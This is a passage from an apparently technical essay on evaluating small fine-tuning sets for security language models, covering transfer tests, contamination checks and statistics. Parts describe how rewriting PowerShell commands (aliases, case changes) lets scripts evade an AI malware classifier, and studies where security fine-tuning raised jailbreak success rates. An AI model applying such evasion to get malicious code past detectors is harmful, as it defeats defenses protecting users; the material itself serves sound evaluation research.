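One success is weak evidence, though. The margin rose in 14 of the 19 scripts with that command. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time, and Fetterman looked at seven commands, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a split by chance. More importantly, Invoke-WebRequest accounts for only four of the 19 misses. Invoke-Expression and its short name account for 13, and the check did not flag them.

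The reversal doesn't fully explain the misses it predicted, either. If the full command name makes Foundation-Sec less likely to flag a script, replacing it with the short name should make the model more likely to flag it. Fetterman suggests that the short name also has a stronger, opposing effect because it disrupts how the model processes the rest of the command. The check takes little effort and could help a developer decide which commands to test first, but a clean result would be only weak evidence that the model catches rewritten commands.

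### A prompt that moved the misses

Fetterman also tried an easier fix, prompting the model to judge a script by its overall purpose rather than by individual constructs. This fixed the misses on Invoke-WebRequest but made other misses worse.

| Rewrite | Missed with original prompt | Missed with purpose prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Invoke-WebRequest, short name | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Invoke-Expression, mixed case | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
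| Invoke-Expression, lower case | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| DownloadString, lower case | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| DownloadString, mixed case | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Across the 43 case changes that Fetterman tested with both prompts, misses rose from 5 with the old prompt to 12 with the new one. A developer who had found only the Invoke-WebRequest problem would have adopted the new prompt and believed the model was fixed. The same could happen with 30 training examples about one command, though Fetterman did not test that.

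The study's main comparison also mixes results from two prompts. Fetterman measured the 4.7-point advantage on ordinary scripts with the purpose prompt, but the 19 misses come from the original prompt. The trade-off is probably real, because Foundation-Sec missed rewritten scripts with both prompts. Still, a fair estimate of its size would use the same prompt for both measurements.

### Security training and refusals

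Security training can also make a model more willing to help attackers. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned several chat models on 54,928 pairs of security instructions and answers. The models scored up to 92.5% on CyberMetric, a security quiz, but became much less safe.

In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (2025), the same researchers repeated the safety tests with a different tool. Mistral 7B failed 9.1% of the prompt-injection tests (which include jailbreaks) before fine-tuning and 68.7% afterwards. Three other models' failure rates rose from 8–10% to 63–72%.

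The training data explains much of this. It describes how to carry out attacks, such as creating malware or phishing, but contains no working code. A model trained to answer requests for such descriptions will refuse fewer of them.

The researchers then had another language model reword the same pairs to add warnings, legal limits and defensive uses. Mistral failed only 6.3% of the tests after training on the reworded pairs. The technical content was meant to stay the same, so most of the difference seems to have come from how the answers presented it.

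ElZemity and colleagues write that the models stayed technically useful after fine-tuning on the reworded data, but they don't report those models' quiz scores or how often they refused harmless requests. The test timings give some reason to doubt the claim. The tests took 69 minutes with untuned Mistral, 112 after the first fine-tuning and 65 after fine-tuning on the reworded data. ElZemity and colleagues attribute the untuned models' speed to quick refusals, so that last version may refuse at least as readily as the untuned one.

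Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, found a much smaller effect with less training data and milder content. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on six datasets and ran three automated jailbreak programs against each version. Their cybersecurity set has 476 examples, and the one they print in the paper recommends anti-malware software. After training on this set, the average attack success rate rose from 18.8% to 21.7%.

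Their detailed results imply 80 harmful requests for each attack program, or 240 attempts in all, so the percentages can be converted into counts.

| Training data | Examples | Successful attacks, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 48 |
| General instructions | 52,002 | 49 |
| Law | 500 | 52 |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 52 |
| Harmful requests, first set | 4,948 | 102 |
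| Harmful requests, second set | 4,994 | 148 |

The 2.9 points amount to seven attacks. General instructions, a rough control, added four, so only three can be attributed to the cybersecurity data. Legal data added exactly as many attacks as cybersecurity data. The spread between random seeds in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* suggests that differences this small could easily be chance.

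The same study helps explain why harmless data can weaken refusals. It fine-tuned a small Llama model on 14,624 general questions, once with the datasets' answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Harmfulness rose far less with the model's own answers, so the damage seems to come mostly from unfamiliar content or style in the answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

Pandey and colleagues' cybersecurity set had only a small effect, though it is still about 16 times the size of Del Rosario's 30 examples. A single pass over 30 definitions and attack analyses is therefore unlikely to change a model's refusals much. The result is weaker evidence about 133 passes, because Pandey and colleagues stopped training once the loss fell to a fixed level, well before a model would have memorised its answers.

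Some security models became safer in certain respects. Weerawardhena and colleagues report that Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct refused or safely answered 92% of 400 malicious requests, significantly more than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although it had no dedicated safety training. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested publicly released fine-tunes of Llama 3.2 1B, including the security model CyberXP_Agent. Compared with Meta's chat version, it scored 2 points worse on general safety but 16 points better on refusing to help with cyberattacks and 10 points better on accepting harmless requests. But its score on general knowledge and reasoning fell by 10 points, so some of its apparent caution about cyberattacks may be a lack of ability.

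## How to test whether a gain carries over to new question types

Foundation-Sec scored perfectly on ordinary scripts but missed rewritten ones. Similarly, a higher score on a familiar quiz doesn't show that a model will do better at written answers or log classification, so a developer who adds a few dozen hard examples needs other tests as well. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) describes the basic method, which is to fine-tune a model on a small amount of the kind of data it fails on and then measure what changes.

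### Inoculation by fine-tuning

The researchers started with models that did well on a standard test and worse on a harder version. They trained each model further on a small sample of hard items, scored it on both tests, and repeated this with larger samples of up to 1,000 items. Each sample contained all the smaller ones, so a difference in scores between two sample sizes came from the added items rather than from drawing a new sample. Plotting both scores against sample size gives two curves, and the gap to close is the difference between the two scores before the extra training.

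Most of the experiments used pairs of sentences, and the model had to decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The hard items targeted known weaknesses, for instance by adding "and true is true" to the second sentence. The results below are for ESIM, one of the two models trained on this task.

| Hard items | Examples used | Hard test | Standard test |
|---|---|---|---|
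| Pointless phrase added to the second sentence | 100 | Over 90% of the gap closed | Still high |
| Spelling errors, or a padded first sentence | Up to 1,000 | Little change | Little change |
| Arithmetic with quantities | 100 | Whole gap closed | Clearly lower |

If the gap closes and the standard score holds, the original training data probably lacked such items and the model could easily learn to handle them. If neither score moves, the weakness probably lies in the model. (With padded sentences ESIM had a gap of only 2.5 points, so there was little to close.)

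A lower score on the standard test means the new data conflicts with the old. In the arithmetic case, 100 examples almost certainly did not teach the model arithmetic. Three rules about where the words "more than" and "less than" appear give the right answer to 82% of those items. The model could close the gap by learning these rules, which then led to wrong answers on ordinary sentences.

The gains in the table came from 100 examples, over three times Del Rosario's 30, and from much older models trained on only one task. Tracking two scores at once is still useful. Liu, Schwartz and Smith also stopped training when the score on separate standard items stopped improving, a safeguard that training for a fixed 500 steps doesn't provide.

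### A hundred examples about tables

In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a RoBERTa-large model already trained to judge statements against Wikipedia tables. They altered statements, for example by changing a name or date, and trained the model on 100, 200 or 300 of them. The last two columns show accuracy on statements where the alteration reversed the right answer.

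| Altered examples | Standard test | Altered test statements | Altered training statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 51.5% | 53.9% |
| 100 | 67.4% | 57.9% | 79.3% |
| 200 | 67.3% | 57.5% | 78.8% |
| 300 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 78.7% |

Almost all of the effect came from the first hundred examples. The flat curve makes it plausible that thirty would have been enough, but this is unknown.

The model gained 25 points on altered versions of statements from its original training data, but only 6 on altered versions of statements it had not trained on. A developer who makes a "new" test by rewriting old training questions could therefore overestimate the gain several times over.

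Most of the seven-point loss that Gupta, Bhat and colleagues report on the standard test seems to have come from statements whose right answer was "neutral". On the standard statements with other answers, accuracy fell by less than a point (68.9% to 68.1%). They attribute the loss to a change in the kind of input, but a simpler explanation may be that they left neutral statements out of the training examples, so the model learned to stop giving that answer. Liu, Schwartz and Smith had warned that a set dominated by one label mostly teaches the model that label. A training set of thirty logs that all show attacks would have the same fault.

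In a second experiment, which altered the tables instead, accuracy on the other statements also fell, from 72.0% to 66.1%, so a missing label doesn't explain everything.

### Several kinds of hard example

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues later extended the method from one kind of hard example to several in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023). They trained each copy of the same table model on 500 examples of a different kind of change, then tested every copy on all five kinds. Part of their grid of results is below.

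| Kind of change in training | Negation | Numbers | Places | Standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 67.2% | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| Negation | 71.9% | 69.6% | 69.7% | 66.9% |
| Numbers | 49.6% | 85.4% | 83.0% | 62.1% |
| Places | 53.9% | 84.6% | 86.1% | 55.8% |
| Paraphrase | 40.8% | 70.3% | 67.8% | 73.6% |

Training on number changes helped with place changes almost as much as training on place changes did, and vice versa. Training on paraphrases made the model worse at negation. A developer who tested only one new kind of change could have concluded that the gains transfer or that the training does harm, depending on which kind they tested.

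In the same data, training on 100 examples of each of the five kinds, again 500 in all, raised the average over those kinds by 5.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the best single kind. For a set of 30, this suggests writing six examples of each of five kinds rather than 30 of one, although nobody ran the comparison at that size.

In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) trained a small question-answering model on passages that ended with a misleading sentence, so the model had to find the right answer elsewhere in the text. They picked the examples on which the model's score varied most over five passes of training. Training on the 500 most variable examples raised accuracy from 63.6% to 76.9%, while training on 700 random ones raised it to 74.6%.

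The paper describes no separate test portion, so the test probably included the training examples, which would inflate both results. Two of its checks are still worth copying. The first was to shuffle the sentences to see whether the model had merely learned to ignore the end of a passage, and the advantage shrank to about a point. The second was an outside trivia test, where accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.6% with the chosen examples and to 40.5% with the random ones.

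Other work lacks these checks. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) trained on 6,000 rows, half of which had a misleading word such as "nobody" added to the second sentence. On pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, accuracy with such words added rose from 25.8% to 90.1%. After training, they tested only that kind of added word, so the gain could be limited to it.

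### Security scores and question format

A new question type can change the format as well as the subject or the attack. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes rewriting 11,842 general exam questions in four formats and fine-tuning GLM4-9B, a chat model with nine billion weights. The two training sets compared here had the same number of rows.

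| Training | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Free answer | Right in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Mixed formats | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 17.0% |

More multiple-choice training raised multiple-choice scores by 5.5 points but did not improve free answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of questions answered correctly in all four formats barely changed, from 6.7% to 6.8%. The training sets were hundreds of times larger than 30 examples, so a lack of data can't explain the failure to transfer, and a narrower set would probably do no better.

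Security models mostly face multiple-choice tests. For Cisco's later reasoning model, Yang and colleagues list six such tests, including one with 2,000 questions. Direct comparisons of the same security question in two formats are rare, but *SecBench* (2024) includes both multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and the short answers separated the models more. On general questions, *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B fell from 64.6% to 40.6%, and GPT-4o from 84.7% to 59.5%, when multiple choice became true or false. (A coin flip would get 50% on single true-or-false questions, so the scoring was presumably stricter than that.)

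Even with the format fixed, scores depend on how the tester runs the quiz. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight security benchmarks with ten models and found changes like these:

| Change in the test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of the options instead of reading a written answer | Gemma 4 31B | 45.7% | 86.6% |
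| The same change | Qwen3.6 35B | 85.9% | 59.2% |
| Accept answers that begin correctly, not only exact matches | Primus-Merged 8B | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Allow 16 tokens for the answer instead of 5 | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% |

These are extreme cases. The median change was 2.8 points among the eight models affected by the choice between option probabilities and written answers. But even that would be two questions on Del Rosario's quiz, where the whole gain was five questions.

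In the audit, a Foundation-Sec model returned mostly empty answers on one benchmark because the prompt contained a literal placeholder. Removing the placeholder fixed the problem. If fine-tuning had taught the model to handle the placeholder, its score would have risen sharply without any new knowledge of security.

When Berriche and colleagues ran all the models under uniform settings, the four security-tuned models each dropped three to seven places on MMLU's computer-security questions, the outside test that Del Rosario used. They also found that a single factor explained 95% of the variation in scores across 23 tasks. Running several more public security benchmarks would therefore add less evidence than running the same number of independent tests.

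### Five training arms

A full test of 30 hard examples needs models that differ in one respect at a time. All five arms start from the same model, here V3, and every trained arm runs for 500 steps with the same batch size and learning rate.

| Arm | Extra training data | Passes over each new example |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | None | – |
| Old data | Unused examples from the original corpus | 1 |
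| Random | 30 random examples | 133 |
| Hard | 30 hard examples | 133 |
| Hard plus look-alikes | The same 30, and 30 harmless look-alikes | 67 |

The random and hard examples should come from one pool, or they will differ in style as well as difficulty. An author could write about 150 examples before anyone tests the model on them. The developer then samples several of the model's answers to each example, takes the hard set from those it often gets wrong but sometimes gets right, and draws a random set of 30 from the whole pool. If the model fails a third of the pool, about ten of the random examples will be hard too. Using an easy set instead of a random one would give a sharper contrast but wouldn't represent what a developer would get without selecting for difficulty.

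The last arm has twice as many examples but the same number of training steps, so it processes each hard example half as often. Saving a copy of the hard arm's model at step 250 solves this, since by then it has also processed each hard example about 67 times.

With eight seeds for each of the four trained arms, the design needs 32 runs, which would take 16 hours at Del Rosario's rate of half an hour per run. The result would still apply only to one particular set of 30 examples. Repeating the experiment with a set written by someone else would show how much the result depends on who writes the examples. Following Liu, Schwartz and Smith, the developer could also train on nested sets of 5, 10 and 20 examples to see whether performance is still improving at 30.

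### Six test sets

Every arm, including the untouched one, takes the same six tests:

1. New multiple-choice questions on the subject of the hard examples.
2. Free answers on that subject.
3. Classification of logs on that subject, half of them harmless.
4. Multiple-choice questions on a security subject absent from the examples.
5. Harmless requests and logs that look like attacks.
6. A test of general ability.

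The multiple-choice and free-answer tests should cover the same facts, as in the work of Liu, Zheng and colleagues. Otherwise, scores could differ because one test covers easier facts. They graded free answers by a majority vote of three language models, which matched human grades on 95% of a sample of 200 answers. For logs, the tester should report missed attacks and false alarms separately.

If the hard examples are attack inputs, the tests also need to include attack families kept out of training and score the best of many attack attempts. If the hard examples concern particular commands, Fetterman's word-removal check can suggest which commands to test first.

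The results table needs a separate column for answers that the scoring program can't read. Berriche and colleagues describe a benchmark that leaves these answers out of the total, so Gemma 4 scored 100% with only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct.

### Reading the results

The hard arm's scores mean little alone. The table gives the likeliest explanation for each pattern across arms and tests.

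| Pattern | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Old data, random and hard arms all gain equally | More training helped, whatever the data |
| Random and hard arms gain equally, old data less | Repeating a small set or learning its style helped, not difficulty |
| Hard arm gains only on the same subject and format | A narrow gain, perhaps from memorised facts |
| Hard arm gains on both multiple-choice subjects, but not on free answers or logs | The model learned the answer format |
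| Hard arm gains on one subject in every format | The examples drew out or added usable knowledge |
| More attacks caught, and more look-alikes flagged | The decision threshold moved |
| More attacks caught, with look-alikes unchanged | The model got better at telling them apart |

Real results will mix these patterns. A model might learn both the answer format and a few facts, which would raise its scores on both multiple-choice tests, but more on the one covering the trained subject.

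Scoring the multiple-choice questions twice, once by the written answers and once by the probabilities of the options, helps to separate the two effects. If the gain appears only in the written answers, the model has probably learned to present answers it could already pick. In that case, the number of unreadable answers should also fall.

*How2Everything* (2026), a paper on written instructions for everyday procedures, suggests two further checks for format learning. The first is to restrict the training topics, since a gain from format should carry over to topics outside the training set, and the new-subject test already covers this. The second is to give the same training to less developed versions of the model, since a weak model should also be able to learn a format. For Foundation-Sec, the nearest equivalent is to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same 30 examples. If Llama gained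 just as much without Cisco's security text, the examples probably didn't draw out knowledge from that text.

### Keeping the test out of the training data

Whoever writes the 30 examples must not see the final test. A developer who wants to look for gaps first should use a separate quiz. Removing copied questions afterwards is a weak substitute. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of an open model, Olmo 3, for reworded versions of programming test problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of those they found.

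For a larger collection, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes three layers of checking: exact matches, near-duplicates and a comparison of meaning. A small set can be checked more thoroughly. Thirty training examples and 240 test questions make 7,200 pairs, few enough for a language model to compare every one and for a person to read the doubtful cases. Each comparison assesses whether learning the example would be enough to answer the test question. Spiesberger and colleagues used a similar criterion, and their automated judge still missed 17% to 30% of the pairs in which one problem was part of another.

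Clean pairs alone don't show that a gain will carry over to new question types. The same researchers split a set of 250 reasoning puzzles in half and trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of 125, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy on the other 125 rose from 66% to 86–88%. Accuracy on a related puzzle test stayed at about 28%, but the model was close to guessing on that test, so a small gain might not have shown up. Training on text that was only similar in topic hardly helped.

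Splitting Del Rosario's quiz in two would remove one source of bias but not the bias from its author's habits, which both halves share. Someone else should write the free-answer, log and new-subject tests, working from a short description of the subject and without seeing the 30 examples.

Multiple-choice questions can also contain clues to their answers. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* reports higher scores when the correct option is made longer, and careful question writers tend to write long correct options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) cites a simple decision tree that got almost 80% on a well-known test of truthfulness without using the questions. A quick check is to give the model the four options without the question. If it scores well above 25%, the question writer should rewrite the options.

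Shuffling the answer options guards against a model's preference for one letter. On clinical questions, *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) found that shuffling changed average accuracy by less than a point. Yet many individual answers can change. When *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) shuffled the options in 20-option questions, Qwen3-8B changed 17.8% of its answers. Moving only the options that the model had practically ruled out changed 15.3% of them.

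Both findings can be true, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) therefore puts the right answer in every position in turn and counts the questions on which the model's choice changes. A question with four options takes four runs, and averaging them gives a steadier score for that question.

### Intervals and sample size

A score on a few questions leaves a wide range of possible true values. For x right answers out of n, a good 95% interval is:

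(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

V4 got 14 of the 20 agent-security questions right, which gives a range of about 48% to 85% for its true accuracy. V3 got 13 right, which gives a range of about 43% to 82%. These ranges overlap too much for the subscores to show whether the last round helped with agents.

Since both models answer the same questions, it is better to compare them question by question, as McNemar's test does. If p is the share of questions that only one of the models got right and d the net gain, the interval for the gain is roughly:

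d ± 1.96 × √((p − d²)/n)

Del Rosario doesn't report p for his last round. If p was 15%, his gain of five questions out of 70 has an interval of about −2 to +16 percentage points.

The same two numbers determine how many questions a new test needs:

n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of size d.

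| Answers that change (p) | Net gain (d) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7 points | about 130 |
| 15% | 7 points | about 240 |
| 21% | 7 points | about 330 |
| 15% | 3.5 points | about 960 |

At p = 15%, a 70-question quiz would detect a true seven-point gain only about a third of the time. The last row matters most for transfer, because a gain that carries over at half strength takes four times as many questions to detect. Tests of new question types should therefore be larger than the test of the trained type, but in practice they are usually smaller. With 240 questions and no observed change, the interval still runs from about −5 to +5 points, so a developer who reports "no transfer" from such a result is claiming too much.

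McNemar's test compares only two individual trained models. To compare two ways of training, the developer should average each one's score over its eight seeds and compare the difference in averages with the variation between seeds. Berriche and colleagues checked their rankings by redrawing the questions at random 5,000 times. The developer can do the same here if they redraw the seeds as well.

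Comparing the hard arm with four others on six tests gives 24 comparisons, and at a 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance. The developer should therefore choose the main comparison before training starts. A sensible choice would be to compare training on hard examples with training on random ones, using free answers.

### The transfer ratio

A single number can summarise how far a gain carries over:

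transfer ratio = gain on the new question type ÷ gain on the trained question type

To measure how much of a gain carries over, the gain on the new question type can be divided by the gain on the trained type. Both gains should be measured against the matched control. A ratio of 1 means the whole gain carried over, 0 means none did, and a negative ratio means the model got worse at the new type. Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions. Its ratio was 0.18 for true-or-false questions, 0 for free-answer questions and −0.39 for fill-in-the-blank questions, measured against the untrained model because no closer control exists.

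The ratio is unstable when the gain on the trained type is small or uncertain. Suppose that gain is seven points on 240 questions, with p at 15%, which gives an interval of about 2 to 12 points. Even if the gain on the new type were known to be exactly 3.5 points, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.6. Del Rosario's interval includes zero, so a ratio based on his quiz would be meaningless.

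Unequal starting scores also distort the ratio between gains on two formats. When Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained on every question in all four formats, multiple choice rose by 5.0 points from 47.7%, and free answers rose by 7.6 points from 26.6%. The free-answer gain was 1.5 times as large in points, but free answers also had more errors to fix. Training removed about a tenth of the errors in each format, and the ratio between those shares is 1.1. Reporting both gains and both starting scores beside the ratio lets readers take this difference into account.

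A model can improve while its score stays at the minimum. V4 cleared none of the 15 harmless logs, and a better version might also clear none while giving "benign" a much higher probability than V4 did. For such a test, the developer should compare how well each version's probabilities separate harmless logs from attacks.
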